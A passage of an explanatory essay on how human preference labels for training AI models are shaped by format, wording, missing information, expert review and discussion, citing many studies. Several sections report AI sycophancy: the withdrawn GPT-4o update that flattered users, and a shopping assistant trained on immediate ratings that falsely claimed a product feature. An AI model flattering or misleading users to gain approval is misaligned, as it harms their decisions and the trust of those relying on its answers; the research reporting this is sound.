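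Ties explain part of the gap, since scores left 19.5% of pairs tied and direct comparisons left 8.5%. If the remaining answers split evenly between the two responses, people answering at random with these shares of ties would agree about 36% of the time using scores and 43% using direct comparisons. On that assumption, and if the 44.2% refers to the preferences that the scores imply, about half of the 13-point gap comes from direct comparisons producing fewer ties.

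The rest may reflect a real advantage of comparing. When the researchers tried the scale themselves, they struggled to distinguish "well tailored" from "very well tailored". Two people can see the same difference between two replies and still disagree about where each belongs on the scale. A direct comparison avoids that problem. But it may also make a difference in length more noticeable, so the extra agreement could come from better judgement or from a shared reliance on length.

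In a later round with the same direct comparisons, Stureborg and colleagues invited back the 8% of annotators who had scored best on the tutorial, raised their pay, offered bonuses and gave them feedback. Agreement rose 16 points to 73.2%, a larger difference than the gap between the formats. Some of the rise could come from more careful work, and some from selecting people who already judged tailoring the way the tutorial taught.

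The format also matters when developers test a finished model, because one format can show a clear difference between two reward models where another shows almost none. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its direct comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and people judged the picks against a reference model's responses. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

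It is less clear what annotators attend to in each format. Bansal and colleagues describe a pair of responses where annotators who compared the two directly preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who gave scores marked the denser one down. The study's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which denser responses received higher scores. The examples suggest that people weigh qualities differently in the two formats, but they don't show which qualities generally count for more in each.

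### Similar requests in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for effects of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Using software, they found seven pairs of requests with similar meanings. 100 annotators had rated requests in these pairs, with 673 cases in which one person rated both requests in a pair. The researchers then read the pairs and judged three to be equivalent. In 47 of the 281 cases from those three pairs (16.7%), the person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart.

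| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm rating of each request | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safeguards | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The largest gap was in the first pair, two requests for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously while defeating its protections, worded in different technical language. One annotator rated the first request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that annotators construct their preferences from whichever words stand out.

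But the requests are not strictly equivalent. The two reactor requests describe different safeguards and different immediate aims. One of the software requests rules out exploiting any weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps and has no such limit. The third pair asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold and where the chief executive studied. These questions are equivalent only in that both are harmless, so nearly everyone rated both close to zero. Without that pair, the share of large gaps rises to about 23%, but that figure is based on only two pairs.

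The average ratings help separate a shared effect of wording from individual inconsistency. On the software pair, more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, but the averages differed by only about one point, so the increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out. Different readings of the requests or noise could produce this, but neither wording made annotators as a group much more lenient. On the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, so the group saw one version as less harmful. Either the wording or the real difference between the requests could explain that.

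PluriHarms annotators did not rate identical requests twice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their ratings by 30 points with no change of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 participants using two pairs of requests with closely matched wordings. They found a statistically significant shift on one pair.

The other four pairs in the main analysis differed in ways that the researchers thought should affect the rating. In one pair, for instance, the second request was for more graphic cruelty than the first. The ratings differed by more than 15 points in the unexpected direction in only 31 of 392 cases. So most annotators did not reverse the expected order by a wide margin, even if their exact ratings were unsteady.

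The half of the annotators who were less consistent across similar requests also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Careful people may see more harm. Another possibility is that the scale has a ceiling. Someone who rates every worrying request between 90 and 100 can never give two of them ratings more than ten points apart, so she would pass a consistency check even if she barely read the requests.

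### Annotators who defend the other response

In *choice blindness* studies, a researcher secretly replaces the option a person chose with one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original study, people compared photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. On ten of the 20 trials, they were then asked to justify their choice on a second page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of those ten trials, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. The page had no letter label and no second response.

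Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 altered trials (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). That interval treats the trials as independent, but each participant contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Thirty-nine people reported none of their four swaps.

In one trial, a participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about brightness as the reason.

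Many of the other justifications were different. Wu sorted them by which response they described:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response now displayed | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the third row resembles the Lucifer example. In the second row, people justified the choice they had made, even though the screen showed something else. They may have remembered their reasons and barely looked at the page. Their justifications are evidence that the first choice had some content. Language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checking, so the shares are approximate.

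Participants also noticed the swaps more often than the 91% suggests, with forty per cent showing some sign of awareness. Eleven reported at least one swap at the time, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have noticed during the task but assumed that the website had made a mistake, or seen no benefit in complaining while being paid. The 91% measures how often people failed to object in writing, so it is an upper limit on how often they noticed nothing.

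Wu takes the results as evidence against the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But failing to notice a swap is partly a failure of memory or attention, so it doesn't by itself show that preferences are unstable. Suppose an annotator compares two replies about a tax deadline and picks the one with the correct date. A few seconds later, she sees the other reply alone and doesn't notice the wrong date. She still had a good reason for her first choice, and she might make it again if she saw both replies together. To show that the choice was arbitrary, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison, which Wu leaves to future work. The responses were also at most 500 characters long, and the selection rule allowed fairly similar pairs, which would make some swaps hard to spot.

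A normal pipeline stores the first click and nobody swaps the responses afterwards, so the experiment also does not show that ordinary datasets contain swapped labels. The 91% figure therefore does not estimate the share of bad labels in practice, and it is not a sound basis for setting the error rate in simulations such as Wu's own tests of reward models on corrupted labels.

The findings matter more where developers rely on written reasons, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. In Wu's study, people sometimes wrote sensible explanations for choices they had not made. The explanations that followed unreported swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer could not have used either to identify them.

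Feedback about past choices can also influence later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face later preferred that face, and others in which false feedback on political answers shifted voting intentions. A platform that reminds annotators of their previous answers could therefore make them look more consistent, and an error in the reminder could change what they prefer.

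Wu also told fifteen language models acting as judges that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Removing that reasoning significantly increased acceptance in four models, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a message urged the models to reconsider a correctly reported choice, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%.

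### Changing the screen and the instructions

Interface changes are difficult to study because they often also change the task. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators test a new screen for judging summaries. The new screen improved the layout and let annotators highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. The average kappa between annotators fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one.

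The new screen may not have caused the fall in kappa. On the old screen, annotators picked the best of five summaries, while on the new one they ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished. They had also used the old screen for six months. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the new screen was part of the problem. The batches of articles also seem to have differed between the two screens.

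Annotators' opinions of the new highlighting tool were a poor guide to how much they used it. All six said highlighting was useful, but one never highlighted a word and another highlighted 509. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees felt some pressure to praise the tool. A developer who wants to know whether an interface affects judgements will learn more from recorded behaviour than from a satisfaction survey.

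Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, better controlled what people valued. Participants compared routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so all groups had the same information about what counted as good.

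People can still sensibly compare routes by either *partial return*, the total points earned along the route, or *regret*, how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A route that collects a few coins while wandering away from the goal can have the higher partial return, while a route that heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it yet has the lower regret. A learning algorithm that infers people's values from their choices has to assume they follow one of these rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule that the algorithm assumed.

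The researchers first displayed a number beside each route, representing either partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. This moved choices significantly towards whichever rule the number represented, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate the number also worked for both rules, with ten people per group. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, the effect carried over for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. The regret group also reported more trouble staying focused.

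Changing only the question had a small effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret, but each group had only nine people, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In a variant with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule produced a significant shift towards regret instead, which suggests that people may not take a question the way its designers intended.

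Such influence does not necessarily make labels worse. In most of the experiments, algorithms that learned from the steered choices produced good driving more often, although training people in partial return had the opposite result. The researchers could check this because they had set the points themselves. A developer collecting preferences about written advice has no such correct values, so she can see that a new question changed the answers but not whether it improved them. The grid results also may not carry over directly to language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions, and most language model training uses judgements of single responses.

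Annotators may also answer differently depending on what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Such a label might be more considered than a spontaneous preference, but the annotator is answering a different question, about how a system should behave rather than which response they like.

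### How a shared procedure can raise agreement

Annotators on a project usually see the same question, scale and screen. If these push everyone in the same direction, agreement goes up.

In the earlier choice between a checklist for closing a dead father's bank account and a message of condolence, suppose that 85% of annotators choose the checklist when asked which response is more useful, and 85% choose the condolences when asked which is more caring. Two annotators then agree about 75% of the time if they are asked the same question, and about 26% of the time if they are asked different ones. If all annotators are asked only which response is "better", and half read that as more useful and half as more caring, two annotators agree 50% of the time.

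A developer who replaced "better" with either of the other words would therefore raise agreement from 50% to 75%. The new wording might be an improvement if she wants to measure usefulness or care. But both words would produce the same level of agreement, even though they lead most annotators to choose opposite responses.

The order of the responses can similarly make a shared habit look like a shared preference. Developers can already prevent this by randomising the order for each annotator. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator picks the left-hand one 70% of the time. If everyone sees the same order, two annotators agree 58% of the time. If each annotator sees a random order, they agree 50% of the time, which is the correct result for equally good responses.

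Scoring each response separately is another way to check for order bias. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators preferred the first response in 43% of direct comparisons and the second in 37%. The first responses also tended to receive higher scores when people saw them alone, so annotators probably preferred them because they were better, not because they came first.

Developers could vary wording and format in the same way, by giving different annotators different versions of the question on a sample of pairs. Agreement between people who saw different versions would be better evidence about the responses than agreement between people who saw the same one. The versions would need to mean the same thing, which is hard to arrange, as the PluriHarms pairs show. Some annotators should also answer the original version twice, so that the developer can subtract their ordinary inconsistency.

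A preference that survives all these changes can still rest on missing information, as in the warfarin example.

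## Quick labels compared with better-informed judgement

Researchers can look for the effects of missing information by comparing ordinary labels with judgements that people make under better conditions. Each improvement in conditions supplies only part of what a considered judgement needs.

| Stronger standard | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified facts | Accurate information about the claims in a response | How much each error matters to the user |
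| Domain experts | Background knowledge and practice in spotting faults | The values of the people who will use the answer |
| More time | A chance to read closely and reconsider | Facts that the annotator doesn't know and can't look up |
| Help in finding errors | Specific information at the moment of choosing | Independence from whoever wrote the help |
| Known outcomes | The consequences of acting on the response | Whether the advice was sound when the user received it |

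Many of these studies compare two groups of people, which makes the results harder to interpret. If crowd workers prefer one answer and doctors prefer another, the doctors may know more, but they may also care about different things. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same person new information and asking her again.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone, then asked crowd workers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers and smaller for cautious ones.

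Tone even reversed the workers' result in one comparison. They marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers from models given no instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. These answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

In another part of the study, one group of workers gave outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, and a second group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group agreed fairly well about which outputs contained factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on AC1, which corrects for chance agreement. But a confident tone could make them all overlook the same errors.

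The researchers took more care in their own checks, which are therefore closer to considered judgement on the facts. The checks are still imperfect because the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The checks also don't show how much a factual error should count against an otherwise useful answer.

### Answers that agree with the user

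Annotators may also favour a response because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the features to predict the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability that annotators would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

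Users are often right, so a preference for responses that agree with them doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 266 misconceptions, for which they knew the correct answer. Five crowd workers compared each pair of responses without access to the internet. One response corrected the user and explained why. The other, which a preference model had picked from 4,096 candidates, convincingly supported the misconception. Workers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

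The researchers did not share the verified facts with the workers and ask them to choose again. The experiment therefore measured how often workers chose a false answer, but not how many would have changed their choice once they knew the facts. The workers were also not the users who held the misconceptions. Those users might find the agreeable answer harder to resist because their own beliefs are at stake.

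Later work has narrowed the original finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore penalise a model for agreeing with users who are right.

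### What lay raters miss in emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compares how lay and clinically trained raters judged replies to distressed Reddit posts. It distinguishes between soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own interpretation. Suppose a user writes that her sister ignored a message because her sister has never cared about her. "That sounds painful" soothes the user. "Your sister is selfish" endorses her interpretation, although the model has only the user's account.

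GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend replies endorsed the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did. The 94 US adults in the lay study still gave the three kinds of reply similar helpfulness scores, averaging 2.73 out of 4 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

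The lay raters also looked for each behaviour directly. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the same replies. Both experts saw a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters saw it in only 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%).

The experts also had trouble judging endorsement. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsement. The researchers tested lay raters on instances where both experts saw endorsement. These were probably the clearer examples, and the lay raters still missed two fifths of them.

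A developer could therefore learn little from helpfulness scores about how often a model endorses what users already think. But the experts recorded what each reply did and didn't judge which reply was better. The study doesn't show that they would have preferred the therapist's replies, or that the lay raters would have lowered their scores if someone had pointed out the endorsement. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly, and they did not measure its effects on users.

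Experts can also reject labels on which ordinary annotators agree. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), human coders and language models assigned topics to text, and a domain expert judged the labels without knowing who had assigned them. The human coders had moderate to high agreement on "ELA Skills Development", but the expert endorsed only 30% of their labels for that topic, compared with 61% of the models' labels. For "Tiered Scaffolding", the expert endorsed 86% of the human labels and 27% of the models' labels. These figures come from a single expert, and another might have judged differently.

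### When physicians disagree

HealthBench is a dataset in which physicians decide whether an AI model's answer to a health question meets a stated criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had just two physicians judging it, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

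That is less agreement than it seems. The physicians decided that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. If every case has one right answer, this much disagreement also means the physicians' average accuracy can't exceed about 89%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* uses similar reasoning to put an upper bound on the least accurate expert's accuracy.

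Most of the variation in the physicians' decisions, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and consistent differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. The 81.8% could include both lasting differences in how physicians see a case and inconsistency within each physician, but the two can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

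Missing information made disagreement more likely. Other physicians had already classified some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit that the medical evidence is mixed. But if a prompt leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician may make different assumptions. Adding those details might reduce disagreement more cheaply than hiring more experts. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

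Physicians also agree more on some judgements than on others. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct and how difficult the questions were. Pairs of physicians agreed about correctness 84.1% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61, but Krippendorff's alpha for difficulty was only 0.21.

On one set of cases in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time, while Claude agreed with them 82% of the time. The higher agreement rate doesn't make Claude the better judge. Suppose 80% of physicians would accept an answer. Two physicians picked at random would agree 68% of the time, but a judge that always accepted the answer would agree with 80% of physicians, even if the minority were right.

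When experts disagree, a developer shouldn't replace the crowd's label with one expert's. She can collect labels from several experts and ask for their reasons. If the experts assumed different things about the patient, she can add the missing detail. If one expert noticed a fact that another overlooked, the developer can point it out and ask both again. They may still disagree, and a single expert label would then hide a real difference of opinion.

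### Help from AI-written criticism

Hiring experts for every comparison is expensive, so a developer might instead show ordinary annotators an AI model's list of possible errors. This helps only if the model finds errors that annotators would miss and the annotators can recognise its false alarms.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to measure how many AI reviewers would find. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. This matters for preference labels because leaving something out can also make a response unsafe, as the missing warning did in the warfarin example. Litvak did not count false alarms, and a developer who combined several systems would get the false alarms from all of them.

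AI assistance has helped people with some kinds of document review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt claims met legal requirements. An assistant that cited relevant passages helped them make 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. It also cut review time by 24% to 34%. Precision (the share of positive findings that are correct) generally rose, and there was no evidence that recall (the share of true cases that reviewers find) fell.

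Some people trust AI suggestions too much. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals in sleep recordings and then revised their marks with an AI model's suggestions. One expert mostly added arousals that the model had suggested. After these revisions, this expert missed the fewest arousals of anyone, but also marked many more that were not there.

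Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) preferred overly strict AI suggestions to overly lenient ones because they found it easier to check a false alarm than to notice a missed problem. This preference makes sense only if people check the AI's suggestions.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a model correctly criticises 16 of them but also wrongly criticises 24 sound answers. Annotators who accept every criticism will agree perfectly about which answers are faulty, but they will be wrong about 28 answers. Annotators who check the criticisms and reject three quarters of the false alarms will each be wrong about ten answers. But they may agree less, because they won't all accept the same false alarms.

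Annotators could check criticisms by searching the web or running code. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, gave AI annotators such tools and found that the tools often, but not always, improved performance. None of these studies measured how human annotators change their preference labels after reading criticism of the responses, so the gains in document review are only indirect evidence that AI criticism would improve those labels.

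### Judging after the outcome

Some faults in advice become clear only after a person acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with an AI shopping assistant. A customer who rates the assistant immediately has to predict how well the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's claims influence her prediction.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying a suitable television would be worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The assistant falsely claims that one television has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure that this is true. She therefore expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest answer would lead her to buy nothing. She has reason to rate the false answer higher, although following it will leave her with −1.

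Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see the consequences of a response, simulated by a language model, before they rate it. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't get a better rating by giving a customer false expectations about a product, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what she believes about it.

When people have limited time to judge answers, training on their approval can raise approval without making the answers more correct. In simulations, Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback. A language model played the customer and supplied both kinds of feedback, so the training data contained no human labels. The simulated customers became steadily more satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate feedback, while the value of their purchases fell sharply.

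The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people from Prolific, 100 for each assistant. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about the products' features and prices. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and participants rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

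| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed between the two assistants, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the more useful one. Buyers who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback lowered their ratings by more than a point on average once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

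This experiment comes closer to measuring considered judgement than the comparisons between crowd workers and experts, because the same people judged twice and had better information the second time. But the researchers gave participants the requirement, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted. Participants also gave the second rating soon after learning the outcome, and nobody checked whether they still held that view a week later.

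Outcomes can mislead people too. A doctor might recommend the safest treatment and the patient might still have a rare reaction. An evaluator who sees only that result may mark down good advice. Showing her many simulated outcomes would reduce the problem, provided the simulation produced rare reactions about as often as they occur in reality.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, describes a conflict between users' immediate approval and other evidence.

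OpenAI's GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

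The episode is good evidence that a model can do well on immediate approval and still fail a later assessment. It is weaker evidence of what users would think on reflection, because the later assessment was OpenAI's, and the company does not describe asking the original testers to reconsider. The thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The expert testers noticed a problem with tone and style but did not explicitly identify sycophancy, so they were not a complete safeguard.

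### Whether a better standard is just someone else's judgement

Where people can check the facts, there is little reason to object that these comparisons merely replace one group's judgement with another's by letting researchers, physicians or company staff overrule the annotators. For example, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, whatever the annotators think. A pharmacist's label deserves more weight on that point because she can show them the evidence, which most annotators would presumably want to see before choosing.

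The objection is much stronger for values. Suppose two answers both explain the bleeding risk, but one tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and the other leaves the decision to her. A physician's training helps him estimate the risk but doesn't give him special authority over how much risk the patient should accept for pain relief. Borgohain and Mariathas note that HealthBench's creators list risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons physicians disagree.

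*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement between experts on subjective questions is more than a data-cleaning problem. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that experts disagree even about code, where people can test whether a program works, and warns that the unstated context behind their preferences can mislead preference learning.

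Many preference labels combine facts and values, but a developer can often separate them by giving annotators the expert's information without the expert's verdict. In the original warfarin example, the developer could show annotators the evidence about bleeding and ask them to choose again. Those who switch to the answer with the warning had been missing a relevant fact. If an annotator keeps her choice after understanding everything the pharmacist knows about the case, the developer needs a reason other than missing information to prefer the pharmacist's label.

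## What reflection and discussion do to judgements

An annotator who changes her label after hearing a colleague's argument may have learned something, or she may just want to end the disagreement. The new label is better evidence of her considered judgement if she endorses it in private and still holds it weeks later. Her reason for changing also matters, because a good argument should influence her more than a bad one or the number of people who disagree with her. If a question has a known answer, researchers can also check whether accuracy rose.

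Studies of discussion need a comparison group, because some labels change whenever annotators judge a pair a second time. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair twice without discussing it, and 12 switch from A to B while 12 switch from B to A. Another 100 discuss the pair between judgements, and 20 switch to B while four switch to A. Both groups have 24 switches, but the discussion gave B a net gain of 16 votes.

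*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compared numerical estimates that people revised with and without discussion. Without discussion, combining people's second answers instead of their first reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The error fell significantly more when people discussed the questions before answering again. Answering a second time therefore explains little of the improvement after discussion, at least for questions with a correct number.

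### Labels that their own authors withdrew

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether annotators would stand by their own reasoning. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could give more than one label, and they explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

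According to the first sentence in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. According to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the second sentence true and another false, but both later rejected their own explanations. The remaining label was "neither", because the maximum price can't be inferred from a low minimum.

Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explained labels. They rejected the other 221 (11.4%) or answered "I don't know".

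| Labels included | Explained labels | Different labels, summed over items | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those their own author still accepted | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accepted | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators withdrew their own mistakes. Roughly a third of the variation beyond one label per item therefore came from labels that everyone who gave them later withdrew. The rest remained, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

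Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors on 188 items, or 37.6%. That figure probably counts every item with at least one explanation that its writer later withdrew. But they define a label as an error only if no annotator still supports the explanation they wrote for it. 129 labels meet that definition, so at most 129 items, about a quarter, contain an error. Even that share would overestimate the error rate in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers drew their items from a collection already known to divide annotators.

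The rise in alpha to 0.50 is more meaningful than the rises developers get by deleting outlying labels, because annotators decided whether to drop their own labels and could keep them even if everyone else disagreed. The further rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, since it comes from keeping only the labels that most colleagues accepted. Colleagues also accepted some labels that the original annotator had given up. In the newspaper example, two of the other three annotators still approved of the explanation for "false" after its author had rejected it.

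But the annotators were not choosing a label again from scratch, and someone could accept that an explanation made sense while still preferring another label. The annotators also read their colleagues' explanations alongside their own, so the study can't separate what they noticed themselves from what they picked up from others.

### Scoring separate criteria first

Another way to slow annotators down is to make them consider several qualities before they choose. Quan (2024) tried this in *DMoERM* with 200 pairs of model responses to creative writing requests, which he randomly divided into two sets. For the first set, three annotators gave an overall preference straight away. For the second, annotators first scored each response on how well it matched the user's intent and on its expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic, and then gave an overall preference.

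Annotators agreed more often on the overall preference when they had scored the criteria first than when they chose directly. They also agreed more on the individual criteria than on the direct choices. This fits Quan's explanation that people disagree partly because one response is better in some respects and worse in others. But the two methods used different response pairs, and the pairs scored by criteria may have been easier to compare.

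Even if the method caused the increase, it may not have brought the labels closer to what annotators would endorse on reflection. Suppose two poems about a goldfish divide annotators evenly. One is richer and more readable, and the other is funnier, but the form has no item for humour. After filling in the form, 80% choose the richer poem because it has the higher total, and the chance that two annotators agree rises from 50% to 68%. The form may have drawn their attention to qualities they had missed, or it may have led them to overlook the humour they had enjoyed. A researcher could find out by showing annotators both of their choices a week later, without the form, and asking which one they stand by.

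Training can raise agreement even more directly. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded online groups discussing chess puzzles and hired annotators to label what each message did in the conversation, whether it expressed a view tentatively, and whether the same kind of message would be useful from an AI facilitator. During training, 12 annotators labelled 34 messages on their own, then revised their labels after seeing reference labels. Their average agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3%.

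The second figure mostly measures how willing they were to adopt the reference. It would have risen in the same way if the reference had been wrong. Zhu and colleagues say as much, warning readers not to treat it as independent agreement. They later had someone label 12 of the conversations again without seeing the existing labels:

| Judgement | Kappa with the reference, before seeing it | Kappa with the reference, after seeing it | Kappa in the later independent check |
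|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Whether it is tentative | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Whether it would be useful from an AI | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |

The last column compares two annotators on different messages, so it doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the other columns. Still, the pattern is plausible. Annotators could identify tentative messages by looking for expressions such as "maybe" and "I think", and agreement on tentativeness stayed high. Usefulness takes more interpretation, and agreement on it was much lower when there was no reference to copy. "Helpful", the usual criterion for preference labels, is more like usefulness than tentativeness.

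### Arguing over disputed answers

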